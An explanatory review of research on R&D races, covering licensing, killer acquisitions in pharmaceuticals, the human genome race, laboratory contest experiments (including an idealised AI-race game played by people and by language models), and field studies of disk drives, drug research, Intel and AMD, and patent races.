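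Licences for the new product work differently, because they can let the loser of the race benefit from its rival's discovery, as *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (Katz and Shapiro, 1987) shows. The paper also finds that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. Whether the loser can expect a licence depends on the size of the innovation. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) finds that equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations, but that the owner of a major one doesn't license it. For example, if a major innovation would earn 1 for a single seller but only 0.8 in total for two competing sellers, no fixed fee could make up for the lost 0.2.

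Firms may keep doing research even when they expect to agree on a licence, so continued research by both sides doesn't rule out a deal. Gans and Stern (2000), in *Incumbency and R&D Incentives*, model an incumbent that will buy a licence from a successful entrant. When patents are weak, the incumbent does its own research to bargain for a better price.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which tests its model on data from the computer disk drive industry from 1977 to 1997, finds that small firms marketed their own innovations when a generation of drives was new and licensed them to others when it was mature. This is some evidence that a small rival with a new kind of product is less likely to sell its innovation to another firm than one improving an old kind.

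### When a large firm buys a small one

Kyle and Meng, in *Strategic Acquisitions and Investments in a Duopoly Patent Race under Uncertainty*, model a large firm that can do research faster than its rival and can offer to buy all or part of that rival. The value of the patent and the cost of finishing change at random, and both firms can see them.

The large firm tends to buy its rival outright when the two are about to compete head to head, often because its own research has gone badly while the patent has become more valuable. It may also buy to stop the small firm from investing early to preempt it. After the purchase, it usually runs only one of the two projects and keeps the other as insurance, which it may restart if the first continues to go badly.

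A weak follower is hardly worth buying. In the example, closing the follower's project adds 0.056 to the firms' combined value when the follower is one step behind, but only 0.008 when it is two steps behind. So a leader that buys a rival probably sees it as a serious threat, unless the leader wants the rival's staff or technology.

Buying a minority stake can also slow a race. If one firm in the one-step race owns 30% of the other and pays 30% of the other's costs, the owner loses less when its rival wins, so it reduces its effort from 0.70 to 0.60. The rival reduces its effort to 0.67, and the firms' combined value rises from 0.61 to 0.63.

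### Drug companies that buy projects and drop them

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied how often firms buy a rival's project to shut it down (*Killer Acquisitions*, 2021). They explain these purchases by both the replacement effect and an incumbent's wish to keep challengers out of its market.

Suppose an incumbent earns 100 from an existing drug. A start-up has a competing drug that would cost 20 to develop and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the start-up will earn 60 and the incumbent's profit will fall to 50. The start-up expects to gain 10 by continuing, so it will sell for anything above that. The incumbent expects to lose 25 if the start-up continues, so it will pay up to 25 to prevent that. Suppose also that the incumbent would earn 130 from owning both drugs. Developing the new one would then add only 15 on average, less than the cost of 20, so the incumbent buys the project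 and drops it.

Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms began between 1989 and 2010. Other firms acquired the owners of 22% of these projects. In nearly a quarter of those cases, the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same disease through the same mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues compared these overlapping projects with other acquired projects, checking for signs of development in each year, such as a new clinical trial.

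After the acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show development in a given year and 20.9% more likely never to show any again. The overlapping and comparison projects had developed at similar rates before the acquisition, so the buyers were not simply buying projects that were already failing. The difference appeared mainly where few competing drugs were on the market, as the model predicts, since a buyer with many competitors has less profit to protect.

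Two checks make innocent explanations less likely. The result held for companies with a single drug, so it does not depend on buyers choosing the best of several projects. Only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did became less productive, which suggests that buyers were not after the researchers.

The size of the deals is also suspicious. American competition authorities must review large mergers before they go ahead. Only overlapping acquisitions clustered just below the value threshold for this review. Firms eventually launched 1.8% of drugs acquired in deals up to 5% below the threshold, compared with 9.1% for deals up to 5% above it.

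Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were meant to end the project. They infer the motive from the pattern of stopped projects. Companies rarely report stopping a project, so they treat long inactivity as a sign that one has stopped. Their comparison between overlapping and other projects is more reliable than their estimate of the number of cases. They leave open whether society loses overall, because the hope of selling to an incumbent may encourage people to start new projects.

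### The race for the human genome

The public Human Genome Project and Celera tried twice to make a deal, and only the second attempt succeeded. Celera's president, Craig Venter, told Congress that when the company started in 1998, it aimed to finish sequencing the human genome in 2001, four years before the public project's original target (*Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter*, 2000).

In September 1998, the public side brought its finishing date forward to 2003. It sped up again in March 1999, moving its target for a rough draft from December 2001 to spring 2000. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* reports $81.6 million in new American grants, as well as about $77 million for the Sanger Centre, the project's main British laboratory.

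The public project already had a proposal to go faster, and rivalry with Celera probably helped it win support. The September plan came out of a year and a half of consultation, which began before Celera existed. *The Human Genome Project*, by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, who helped to lead the public side, reports that some of the project's largest laboratories had wanted to go much faster since the mid-1990s. It also lists Celera's arrival among the reasons for the 1999 decision, which required a tenfold increase in output within months. The three had feared that the genome might be available only to paying subscribers.

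Celera and the public genome project met on December 29, 1999, to discuss combining their data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rush to Crack Genetic Code Breeds Trouble*, the public side was willing to give Celera exclusive commercial rights for six to twelve months, but Celera wanted five years. The Sanger Institute's *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* (2000) puts Celera's demand at up to four years. Celera also wanted rights over later improvements and over products such as DNA chips.

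The two sides' goals conflicted. The public side released its data within 24 hours, so Celera could use them without a deal. Celera needed a deal to keep the combined data from its commercial competitors, but granting that for years would have brought about the result the public side was racing to prevent. When one of the project's funders released a letter setting out the dispute, the head of Celera's parent company called it a breach of trust and said he didn't want to talk to the public side any more.

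A few months later, when both drafts were nearly ready and the White House was pressing for a settlement, Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy brought the two leaders together at his home. They announced their drafts jointly on June 26, 2000, and also agreed to publish at the same time, which they did in February 2001. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Reach Milestone in Mapping of Human Genome* describes the result as a dead heat, although Celera had used the public data and its draft was more complete.

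This deal divided only the credit. Neither side gave up its data policy or stopped work, and the public project published a finished version in 2003. The truce was easier to reach because it left out the issue over which the first talks had failed, and because the race for a draft was nearly over.

### What breaks deals

The firms in most of these models know each other's position. If they don't, a deal can fail even though both would gain from it. Suppose the leader in the two-step race makes one final offer to buy its rival and close the project, without knowing whether the rival has secretly caught up. A rival that is still behind will accept 0.055, but one that has caught up will refuse anything below 0.304. Unless the leader is at least 88% sure that its rival has caught up, it does better to offer the lower price. A rival that has caught up will then refuse, and both firms will race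 for the last step at full effort.

Agreements to slow down also need a way to check each firm's effort. If two firms with one step left both keep to 0.27, the effort that is best for them jointly, each place is worth 0.36. If one secretly works at 0.57, its place is worth 0.43 and its partner's only 0.25, less than the 0.30 each would have had without an agreement. A closed laboratory is easier to verify than a slower pace of work, so a buyout is less exposed to cheating.

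New entrants can make a buyout pointless. If the leader closes its rival's project and another firm takes the rival's place, the leader has paid for only a temporary break from competition. In the example, the purchase no longer pays if a replacement with two steps left appears within about two years on average. Cunningham and colleagues also note that when several incumbents face the same newcomer, each would like another to pay to remove it.

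Legal fees and other costs matter most when the gain from a deal is small. In the example, the licence fee is about 0.23 but the firms' joint gain is only 0.022, so the deal fails if arranging it costs more than about a tenth of the fee. Kyle and Meng assume costs of 20%, which would rule out this licence but not the buyout.

Competition law may forbid a deal that suits both firms, since customers and other outsiders have no say in it. Grossman and Shapiro doubt that the authorities would approve a joint venture that only coordinated research budgets, without a shared laboratory. In 2009, the American authorities opposed a $282 million deal in which Thoratec, the only American seller of a type of heart pump, would have bought a company testing a competing pump. But *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, 2024) reports that authorities hardly ever challenge acquisitions of start-ups, so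 the law is a weaker obstacle when the follower is still small.

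## Testing the predictions in the laboratory

The models predict how hard each side will work from every position, but researchers who study real wars, patent races or lobbying can often observe only the outcome, not the effort (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee, 2024, *Experimental Research on Contests*). In a laboratory, experimenters can set the prize, the costs and the starting positions, and record every choice.

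### How a laboratory race works

Kassab and Xie use a typical design in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. They matched 94 people anonymously in pairs. The first player in a pair to reach 16 points won 20 units of money, worth 5 Canadian dollars. In each round, both players saw the score and then simultaneously chose to invest 0, 1 or 2 points, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units. If both invested, each gained an extra point by learning from the other. Everyone ran ten races against changing opponents, sometimes starting level and sometimes two or four points ahead or behind.

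The experimenters assign the head starts, so ability can't explain why starting leaders and followers behave differently. Comparisons made later in the race are less reliable. By the fifth round, some players are ahead because they like to invest heavily, so comparing leaders with followers partly means comparing eager investors with cautious ones.

A laboratory race shows how people respond to the incentives in a model, but not whether a real race has those incentives. When a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong about how people reason, or the players may have misunderstood the rules.

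### How effort depends on position

Harris and Vickers predict that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap narrows. In the most direct test, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the size of the gap mostly did not affect investment as predicted. The race did not resemble a monopoly even when one player was well ahead. Players who were level invested more near the finish. But players in general invested more the further they had progressed, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, so the increase among level players may have little to do with rivalry between equals.

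Kassab and Xie found more support for a different model. Their race involves no luck and builds on the work of Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a small lead can be decisive. Players who are level should both invest 2. Once a follower is two or more points behind, it should invest nothing and the leader should cut its investment to 1. The table shows average investment in 470 races, half of them long (starting near 0 points) and half short (starting near 8).

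| Position at the start of a round | Predicted investment | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1, if ahead by two or more | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0, if behind by two or more | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order was as predicted, but the differences were much smaller. Followers in particular kept going for longer than they should have. When they were two points behind, they invested nothing only 21% of the time and chose the maximum 61% of the time. The share of the time they invested nothing rose to 33% at three points behind, 53% at four and about 94% at five or more. Leaders were also slow to relax, and still chose the maximum 73% of the time when they were two points ahead.

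Followers who persisted rarely won, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. Their persistence also reduced the pair's joint earnings. Pairs that started two points apart in a long race lost 20% of the most they could have earned together, and pairs four points apart lost 14%, although the theory predicts no loss in either case. Pairs that started level lost 27%, less than the predicted 38%, partly because one player often pulled ahead and the contest became less intense.

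Players' behavior was closer to the predictions in the second half of each session, so experience seems to help. Players also invested more after a round in which both had gained the extra point for learning from each other. Kassab and Xie interpret this to mean that the shared knowledge encouraged them to invest. But players received that point only if both had invested, so the result may simply mean that pairs who competed in one round kept competing in the next.

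The two experiments' results may differ because people see more easily that a lead is decisive when progress involves no luck. In Zizzo's race, a follower could always hope for a good draw, and people may overestimate the chance of one.

Two other experiments that Kassab and Xie summarise largely matched the predictions. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) tested the theory that level rivals innovate to escape each other. When they increased competition in the product market, level players invested more and followers invested less, as in the earlier numerical example. Silipo (2005) let players choose whether to invest jointly or separately. Level players were more likely than unequal ones to cooperate at the start, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

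### Allowing for mistakes

Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied endless races, in which players compete for one prize after another. Kassab and Xie report that players responded less to changes in costs and prizes than a Markov perfect equilibrium predicts. Quantal response equilibrium, a version of the theory that allows for mistakes, fitted the players' behavior much better.

In this version, people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the commonest form, someone choosing between options worth a and b picks the first with probability

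e^(λa) / (e^(λa) + e^(λb))

where λ measures how precisely they choose. At λ = 0, they choose at random, and as λ grows, they almost always choose the better option. In equilibrium, everyone also allows for the mistakes that others make.

Suppose a follower has no chance of winning, so that quitting is worth 0 and another round of full investment is worth −0.8. With λ = 1, the follower still invests 31% of the time. If the round cost 4 instead, the follower would invest 2% of the time. The low cost of investing may therefore explain why the followers in Kassab and Xie's experiment were so persistent, since a round of full investment cost them a twenty-fifth of the prize.

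Mistakes also make behaviour change more gradually as costs rise. In theory, the follower in the two-step race with a fixed cost quits as soon as progress costs slightly more than a level position is worth. People near that point would sometimes quit and sometimes stay, so a small change in costs would probably not end a race.

### Overspending

In lottery contests, people usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. They also overspend in all-pay auctions with more than two players, though not necessarily with two. Chowdhury and colleagues list many possible reasons, including mistakes, enjoyment of winning, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than others.

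Enjoyment of winning would have to be very strong to explain overinvestment by itself. In Boosey and Brown's contest for a 500-token prize, players who had no reason to care which rival won invested 123 tokens on average. The equilibrium investment is 5/36 of the prize, or about 69 tokens. For 123 tokens to be the equilibrium, winning would have to be worth 886 tokens, with enjoyment accounting for the 386 tokens beyond the prize.

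Practice helps to show whether people overspend by mistake or because they enjoy winning, since they can learn to avoid mistakes but may enjoy winning just as much after many rounds. Overspending typically declines when people repeat a simple contest, which suggests that mistakes account for part of it. It does not always decline in contests with several battles, perhaps because enjoyment matters more there or because these contests are too complicated to learn quickly.

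The tug-of-war is one of the clearest cases in which the theory fails. When the higher bid wins each battle, the theory predicts that two equal sides will bid most in the first battle and that the loser will then largely give up. *The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018) found that players often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more in later ones. Players may not have realised how much the first battle should decide, or may have been unwilling to accept its result.

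Bids also tended to rise as the contest went on, although how long it had lasted should have made no difference. This may be a sunk cost effect, in which people who have already spent a lot are reluctant to let it go to waste. But the most determined players are also the most likely to produce long contests, which would raise the average bid in later battles even if nobody cared about past spending. This result alone can't show which explanation is right.

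Deck and Sheremeta also compared three changes that should reduce bids equally: a smaller prize, greater impatience and a larger winning margin. The larger margin reduced bids most. A finish that looks far away may therefore discourage people more than the models imply.

Losing ground discourages people, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that it discourages weaker contestants more than stronger ones. The experiments also give some evidence about why. In a best-of-three contest, the winner of the first battle may try harder in the second because it has more at stake, which economists call strategic momentum, or because winning has made it more confident, which is psychological momentum. The two explanations differ most clearly at one win each, when both sides have the same amount at stake but only one has just won. In an experiment by Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2013), which used lottery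 battles and an extra prize along the way, the results supported strategic momentum. A competitor that loses an early round should therefore recover its effort if the stakes become equal again.

### An experiment on unsafe development

Most of these experiments let players choose only how much to spend. Fernández Domingos and Han had players choose between safe and unsafe development. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the data from 338, after excluding those who failed a comprehension test, ran out of time or could not complete the race for other reasons.

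Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more than a safe one in that round, whatever the rival did. But it raised the player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

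Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Participants chose it 56% of the time in both groups. The second was that people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose unsafe development, but it did not.

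The rules may explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A single unsafe choice is enough to win. If the maximum risk is 90%, that choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises average earnings to 99 units. If the maximum is 60%, the risk is about 7% and average earnings rise to 103 units. Increasing the maximum risk therefore does little to deter a player who wants to get just ahead of a cautious rival.

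Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time, a barely significant difference. However, the group took part months later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

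The best-known results come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. In the fullest of these, a player who had just played safe was more likely to switch to unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. The odds were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

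The evidence about position is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, suggests. In two of the paper's models, the effect of the gap between players can depend on both players' last moves. In both models, if both players had just played safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development. This effect is significant in the model that includes the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048) but not in the one without it (p = 0.11). If the player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimate reverses, and players further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model that averages over these situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose unsafe development, but not significantly.

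Even the result for players who had just played safe can be explained without a fear of falling behind, because followers with no hope of catching up would still take more risks than leaders. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so each unsafe choice gains 1.4 units at no risk. For a player who is sure to win a nine-round race, an unsafe choice raises the risk of a setback by about 7 percentage points if the maximum risk is 60%. With about 110 units at stake, that is an average loss of about 7 units, far more than the 1.4 units gained.

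### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Each model read the rules and the current score, then chose a move. The two researchers who ran the human experiment also took part in this one.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
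| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Groups with similar averages can still behave differently. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was high, while people hardly responded to the maximum risk. The best predictor of what people did was their rival's last move, but for GPT-5-nano it was the gap. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People followed all eleven, while nearly all of the two Claude models' races followed just two of them.

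A player's position in the race had no consistent effect on how often it chose unsafe development. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described its executive as fond of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Without such instructions, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about 85% of the time in every position. Pham and colleagues think GPT-5-nano's order may have reversed because players that often choose unsafe development move faster and so end up in front. The same problem affects the comparison of leaders and followers in the human experiment.

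It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about updating the score and 17% of questions about expected earnings. Presenting the same game through a different story changed the model's share of unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points.

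### From players to companies

Neither experiment can predict how often an AI company would cut corners. The human players were strangers competing for £2 in a session of about twenty minutes. A company's decision involves managers, staff and investors, who can talk to rivals, monitor them and worry about their own reputation for years. The danger in the experiment threatened only the player who created it, and everyone knew exactly how large it was. Labelling the choices "safe" and "unsafe" may also have influenced people who wanted to seem responsible.

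The language models' choices are even weaker evidence about companies, because they depend so much on the instructions. Changing the description of the executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, differences in measured risk tolerance made almost no difference to how often they chose the unsafe option.

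The human experiments are more useful for checking a mechanism. If people in a simple race with clear rules do not respond to an incentive as a model predicts, there is less reason to rely on that prediction in a complicated race. Companies may still behave differently from the participants, because they can hire experts to work out the best strategy and because competition may eliminate companies that choose badly.

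### Which predictions survive

Laboratory experiments have supported the models' predictions about who works harder more than their predictions about how much anyone spends. The most useful correction is to expect a follower that is only slightly behind to keep competing when the models predict it will quit.

| Prediction | Laboratory result |
|---|---|
| Level rivals work hardest | Supported by Kassab and Xie, but Zizzo found that the gap mostly did not matter as predicted |
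| The leader works harder than the follower | Mixed: true for Kassab and Xie, but not for Zizzo when the follower was close |
| A follower gives up | True when it is far behind, often false when it is slightly behind |
| Level rivals work harder near the finish | Observed by Zizzo, but perhaps only because effort rose with progress in general |
| Fiercer market competition spurs level firms and discourages followers | Supported |
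| Level rivals stop cooperating near the finish | Supported |
| The first battle of a tug-of-war is the hardest fought | Not supported: bids start too low and then rise |
| Players spend the equilibrium amount | Usually false in lottery contests, where they overspend |
| A greater private danger makes players more careful | No difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90% |
| Followers choose unsafe development more than leaders | Unsettled: the result depends on the player's last move and on the statistical model |

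## Testing the predictions in real industries

Companies have more time, money and expert advice than participants in laboratory experiments, so they might behave more closely to how the models predict. To test this, researchers have to identify a race, work out who was ahead and show that the rivals were responding to each other.

### What makes field tests difficult

Patent records show who won a race, but usually reveal little about the firms that lost. Similar products are also weak evidence of a race. In the 1990s there were at least 12 ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, and critics took such cases as a sign of wasteful duplication. In *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?*, Cockburn (1999) replies that patients respond differently to similar drugs, so doctors may need several.

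Leads are hard to measure because firms keep their progress secret, and because a firm can be ahead in today's product but behind in developing the next one. Most of the theory is also about single projects, but companies usually publish only their total research spending, which may not change when they speed up one project and slow down another.

Better opportunities can also raise every firm's effort at once. Suppose two firms work alone on separate one-step projects, and a scientific discovery raises both prizes from 1 to 2. Each firm then raises its effort from 0.36 to 0.54. An observer who saw both budgets rise might think one firm was reacting to the other, although they are not competing.

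### Disk drives: followers innovate more

Makers of computer disk drives competed to store more data in the same area. The firm with the densest drive could take significant market share from the others, according to *Is AI like disk drives*, a question posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Storage density is therefore a fairly clear measure of who was ahead.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. This fits Reinganum's model, in which a challenger works harder than an incumbent that still earns profits from an old product. Lerner accounted for changes in technological opportunity, firms' difficulty raising money, and firms entering and exiting.

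Launch schedules could produce the same pattern without any rivalry. Suppose two firms take turns launching a drive denser than anything on sale. The firm that launched most recently is always ahead, so the next launch always comes from the firm behind. Followers would seem to innovate far more than leaders, even if each firm were only keeping to its own schedule.

Another of Lerner's results counts against this explanation. The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when there were many entrants. In both cases, firms have less reason to respond to a particular rival but still have launch schedules, so rivalry probably explains at least part of the difference.

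In *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues studied storage density among the world's disk-drive makers from 1965 to 1998. They also found that the leaders in one year were less likely to innovate in the next than the firms right behind them. But firms that were behind stayed in business longer than a winner-take-all race would allow. Carroll and colleagues tried to explain these firms' survival by their market positions, with little success.

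A simpler description, in which each firm's density grows by a random percentage, fitted better. Suppose every firm starts with a density of 1 and each year has an even chance of doubling it or staying the same. After four years the average density is about 5, but individual firms can range from 1 to 16. A firm one doubling behind another has a 25% chance of drawing level in the next year.

Leaders in such an industry tend to stay ahead, but only by luck. *Selection and variation in organizational evolution* (Carroll, Harrison and McKendrick, 2012) uses simulations to show that differences between firms can keep growing even when the market favours those with better technology. A widening gap therefore does not by itself show that the follower has become discouraged.

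### Why established disk-drive makers were late

A firm that sold many drives of one size could still be late in adopting the next. Desktop computers mostly used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Across four changes of size, only about half of the established makers ever adopted the new one, and those that did adopted it about two years later than newcomers.

In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) asks how much of this delay came from the replacement effect, which Igami calls cannibalisation. Nobody can observe what the same firms would have done without old products, so Igami modelled the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives.

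Igami used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers switched between the two sizes, and how profits depended on the number of firms selling each. Igami then estimated the innovation costs that best explained when firms entered, left or adopted the new drive. These estimates let Igami simulate the industry again with one incentive removed. To remove cannibalisation, for example, the simulation splits each established firm into one that sells old drives and one that can launch new drives without taking lost sales of old ones into account.

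The table shows how far established firms lagged behind newcomers in adopting the new drive. The gap is the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established firms that had adopted it, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Simulation | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All incentives present | 10.3 |
| No cannibalisation | 5.3 |
| No attempt to preempt rivals | 16.5 |
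| No cost advantage for established firms | 51.7 |

Removing cannibalisation roughly halves the gap. In the published version, *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma* (Igami, 2017), cannibalisation explains at least 57% of it.

In the 2013 estimates, innovating cost established firms less than half of what it cost newcomers. This is evidence against the common explanation that such delays come from the inertia of large organisations. But the estimates combine the effects of inertia and experience, so some established firms may have suffered from inertia that their experience outweighed.

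The simulations also show preemption. An established firm's chance of adopting the new drive rises to 37% a year around 1988, just before demand takes off, and then drops to 1%. By then, about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and entering the market was no longer profitable.

These results depend on the model's assumption that firms understood how their industry would develop. If established firms failed to foresee the demand for smaller drives, their error could appear in the model as a reluctance to lose old sales.

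### Drug research: firms do not match each other's spending

Total research budgets don't show how much a company spends on each programme. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) avoids this problem by using confidential records from ten drug companies, which show spending on individual programmes such as the search for ACE inhibitors. The records cover more than 17 years, and the companies did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research.

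Cockburn compares the simplest kind of race to a gold rush. After news of a discovery, everyone hurries to the same place, and each nugget one person finds leaves fewer for the rest. If drug research worked this way, a firm would spend more when its rivals did, and its rivals' success would reduce its own.

Cockburn and Henderson needed a record of scientific opportunities so they could separate companies' reactions to rivals from their reactions to new science. Their most successful method was to treat each year's 100 most cited life sciences papers as events that might prompt companies to invest.

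Neither prediction held. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its spending the year before. Spending was only weakly correlated across firms, and the correlation did not hold up once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for shared opportunities. Firms also did not change their spending at the same time as their rivals.

Firms seemed to benefit from their rivals' success. Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity as important patents per dollar, counting a patent as important if it was filed in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A firm whose rivals were 10% more productive than average was itself about 2% more productive. Firms apparently learned from each other's discoveries, although they could also all have been helped by an opportunity that the list of papers missed.

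This is good evidence against a simple spending race, but firms may still have responded to each other in other ways. In the two-step race, the leader speeds up and the follower slows down after the first success, but both speed up if the follower draws level. A study that combines these cases may find only a weak correlation between rivals' efforts, because they move in opposite directions in the first case and rise together in the second. Cockburn similarly raises the possibility that a firm will give up when a rival has a large head start.

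Drug companies also change their budgets slowly. They rarely open or close a programme, and funding is usually steady for three to five years, so a firm may respond to a rival only after a long delay. The study covers the search for new drugs, not the clinical trials that follow, where Krieger found that firms do respond to news of a close rival's failure.

### Intel and AMD: a leader that might have innovated more alone

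Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers between 1993 and 2004. Researchers can compare the two companies' processors using standard speed tests, so they do not have to rely on patents to measure innovation. Intel was ahead until AMD drew level in 2000. AMD spent 20% of its revenue on research and Intel spent 11%, but AMD was much smaller, so these shares do not show that it made the greater effort.

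In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a model of the processor industry and simulated it without AMD. In the simulation, processor quality improved 4.2% faster, but prices were 50% higher, leaving consumers about $12 billion a year worse off overall.

This is the opposite of the one-step race, where having a rival nearly doubles a firm's effort. The results differ because processors last a long time. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements, so Intel was competing with the processors it had already sold.

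Suppose every customer owns a chip worth 100 to them, and Intel can develop one worth 130. Ignoring production costs, Intel could charge up to 30 for the new chip if it were a monopolist, and would sell these customers nothing without the new chip. If AMD sold a chip worth 120 for very little, Intel could charge only about 10. A monopolist with a steady supply of first-time buyers could keep selling them the old chip for up to 100 instead of developing the new one.

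Goettler and Gordon find that Intel would have innovated less as a monopolist than in competition with AMD if first-time buyers had arrived fast enough. Intel and AMD together also innovate more than Intel alone if the simulated firms ignore how today's prices affect future demand, which leads them to charge less.

In the simulation, making AMD as capable as Intel slowed innovation further. The rate was about 16% lower than with the real AMD, because competition on price reduced the reward for improving.

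How leaders and followers behave in the model depends on how easily the follower can learn from the leader. Intel and AMD licensed much of their technology to each other, so the model makes it easier to catch up than to move ahead. The lead then changes hands repeatedly if the two firms are equally capable. The leader works less hard as its rival catches up, because losing the lead is only a temporary setback.

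When followers can't learn from leaders, the two firms compete hard at first, and a follower that falls seven steps behind stops innovating. The leader works hardest when the follower is one step behind, and puts in less effort as the gap grows. Without this learning, being four steps ahead instead of four behind is worth over $300 billion, compared with $75 billion with it.

No one can observe the industry without AMD, so this result depends on estimates of what customers wanted. Competition would have increased innovation if buyers had cared much more about quality and much less about price. Goettler and Gordon's estimates are far from that point, so the finding that competition reduced innovation is more convincing than the exact figure of 4.2%.

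### Patents: finding races after the event

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patents for the telephone. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) looked for modern cases like this in American patent records.

The patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months. If two firms file for the same invention within that time, the second cannot have read the first's application. An examiner later rejects the overlapping claims in the second application and cites the first as the reason. Thompson and Kuhn searched 4.2 million documents for these rejections and counted each pair of applications filed less than 18 months apart as a race.

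By this measure, 10% to 11% of patents were in races. IPWatchdog reports shares of 16% in computing and 5% in biotechnology. It also reports that firms in the most contested fields applied for 53% more patents. Competition may have caused this, but those fields may also have offered more to discover.

Most losers (67%) still received a patent on a narrower set of claims. This fits models in which work done during a race keeps some of its value, and suggests that a winner-take-all model would overstate what most of these firms stood to lose.

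Thompson and Kuhn studied the effect of winning a patent race by comparing firms that filed within six months of each other. In so short a period, an accident such as a lawyer's illness could decide who filed first. The 100 firms with the most patents won about half of their races, much as they would have by chance.

Thompson and Kuhn found that winners were 11% more likely than losers to build on their own invention, and did 14% more follow-on work in total. They measured this by counting later patents in which a firm cited its original one. Because citation habits vary, they also compared the wording of the patents and found that winners' later work was closer to the original invention. But winning a race had no clear effect on a company's total research spending or profits, because large companies win and lose many races at once.

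The method cannot measure how hard either firm worked during the race, and some of the firms probably never knew they had a rival. The method also misses any race in which one side gave up before filing, so it cannot test the prediction that a small head start makes a follower quit at once.

### Why the studies can all be right

| Study | Measure of position | Who worked harder | Theory it supports | Main threat to the inference |
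|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk drives: Lerner | Storage density | Firms behind the leader | Challengers outwork incumbents | Firms that have just launched are ahead and not due to launch again |
| Disk drives: Carroll and colleagues | Storage density | Firms right behind the leaders | Random growth, with no single winner | Luck and strategy can produce similar gaps |
| Disk drives: Igami | Established firm or newcomer | Newcomers, which adopted sooner | Replacement effect, partly offset by preemption | Firms may have misjudged demand |
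| Drug research: Cockburn and Henderson | None; compares rivals' spending | Not tested | Many prizes and shared knowledge | Opposite reactions may cancel out, or come late |
| Processors: Goettler and Gordon | Processor speed | Intel would innovate more without AMD | A monopolist must improve a durable product to keep selling it | Nobody can observe Intel without AMD |
| Patents: Thompson and Kuhn | Who filed first | Winners, after the race | Past work keeps its value | Races that end early are missing |

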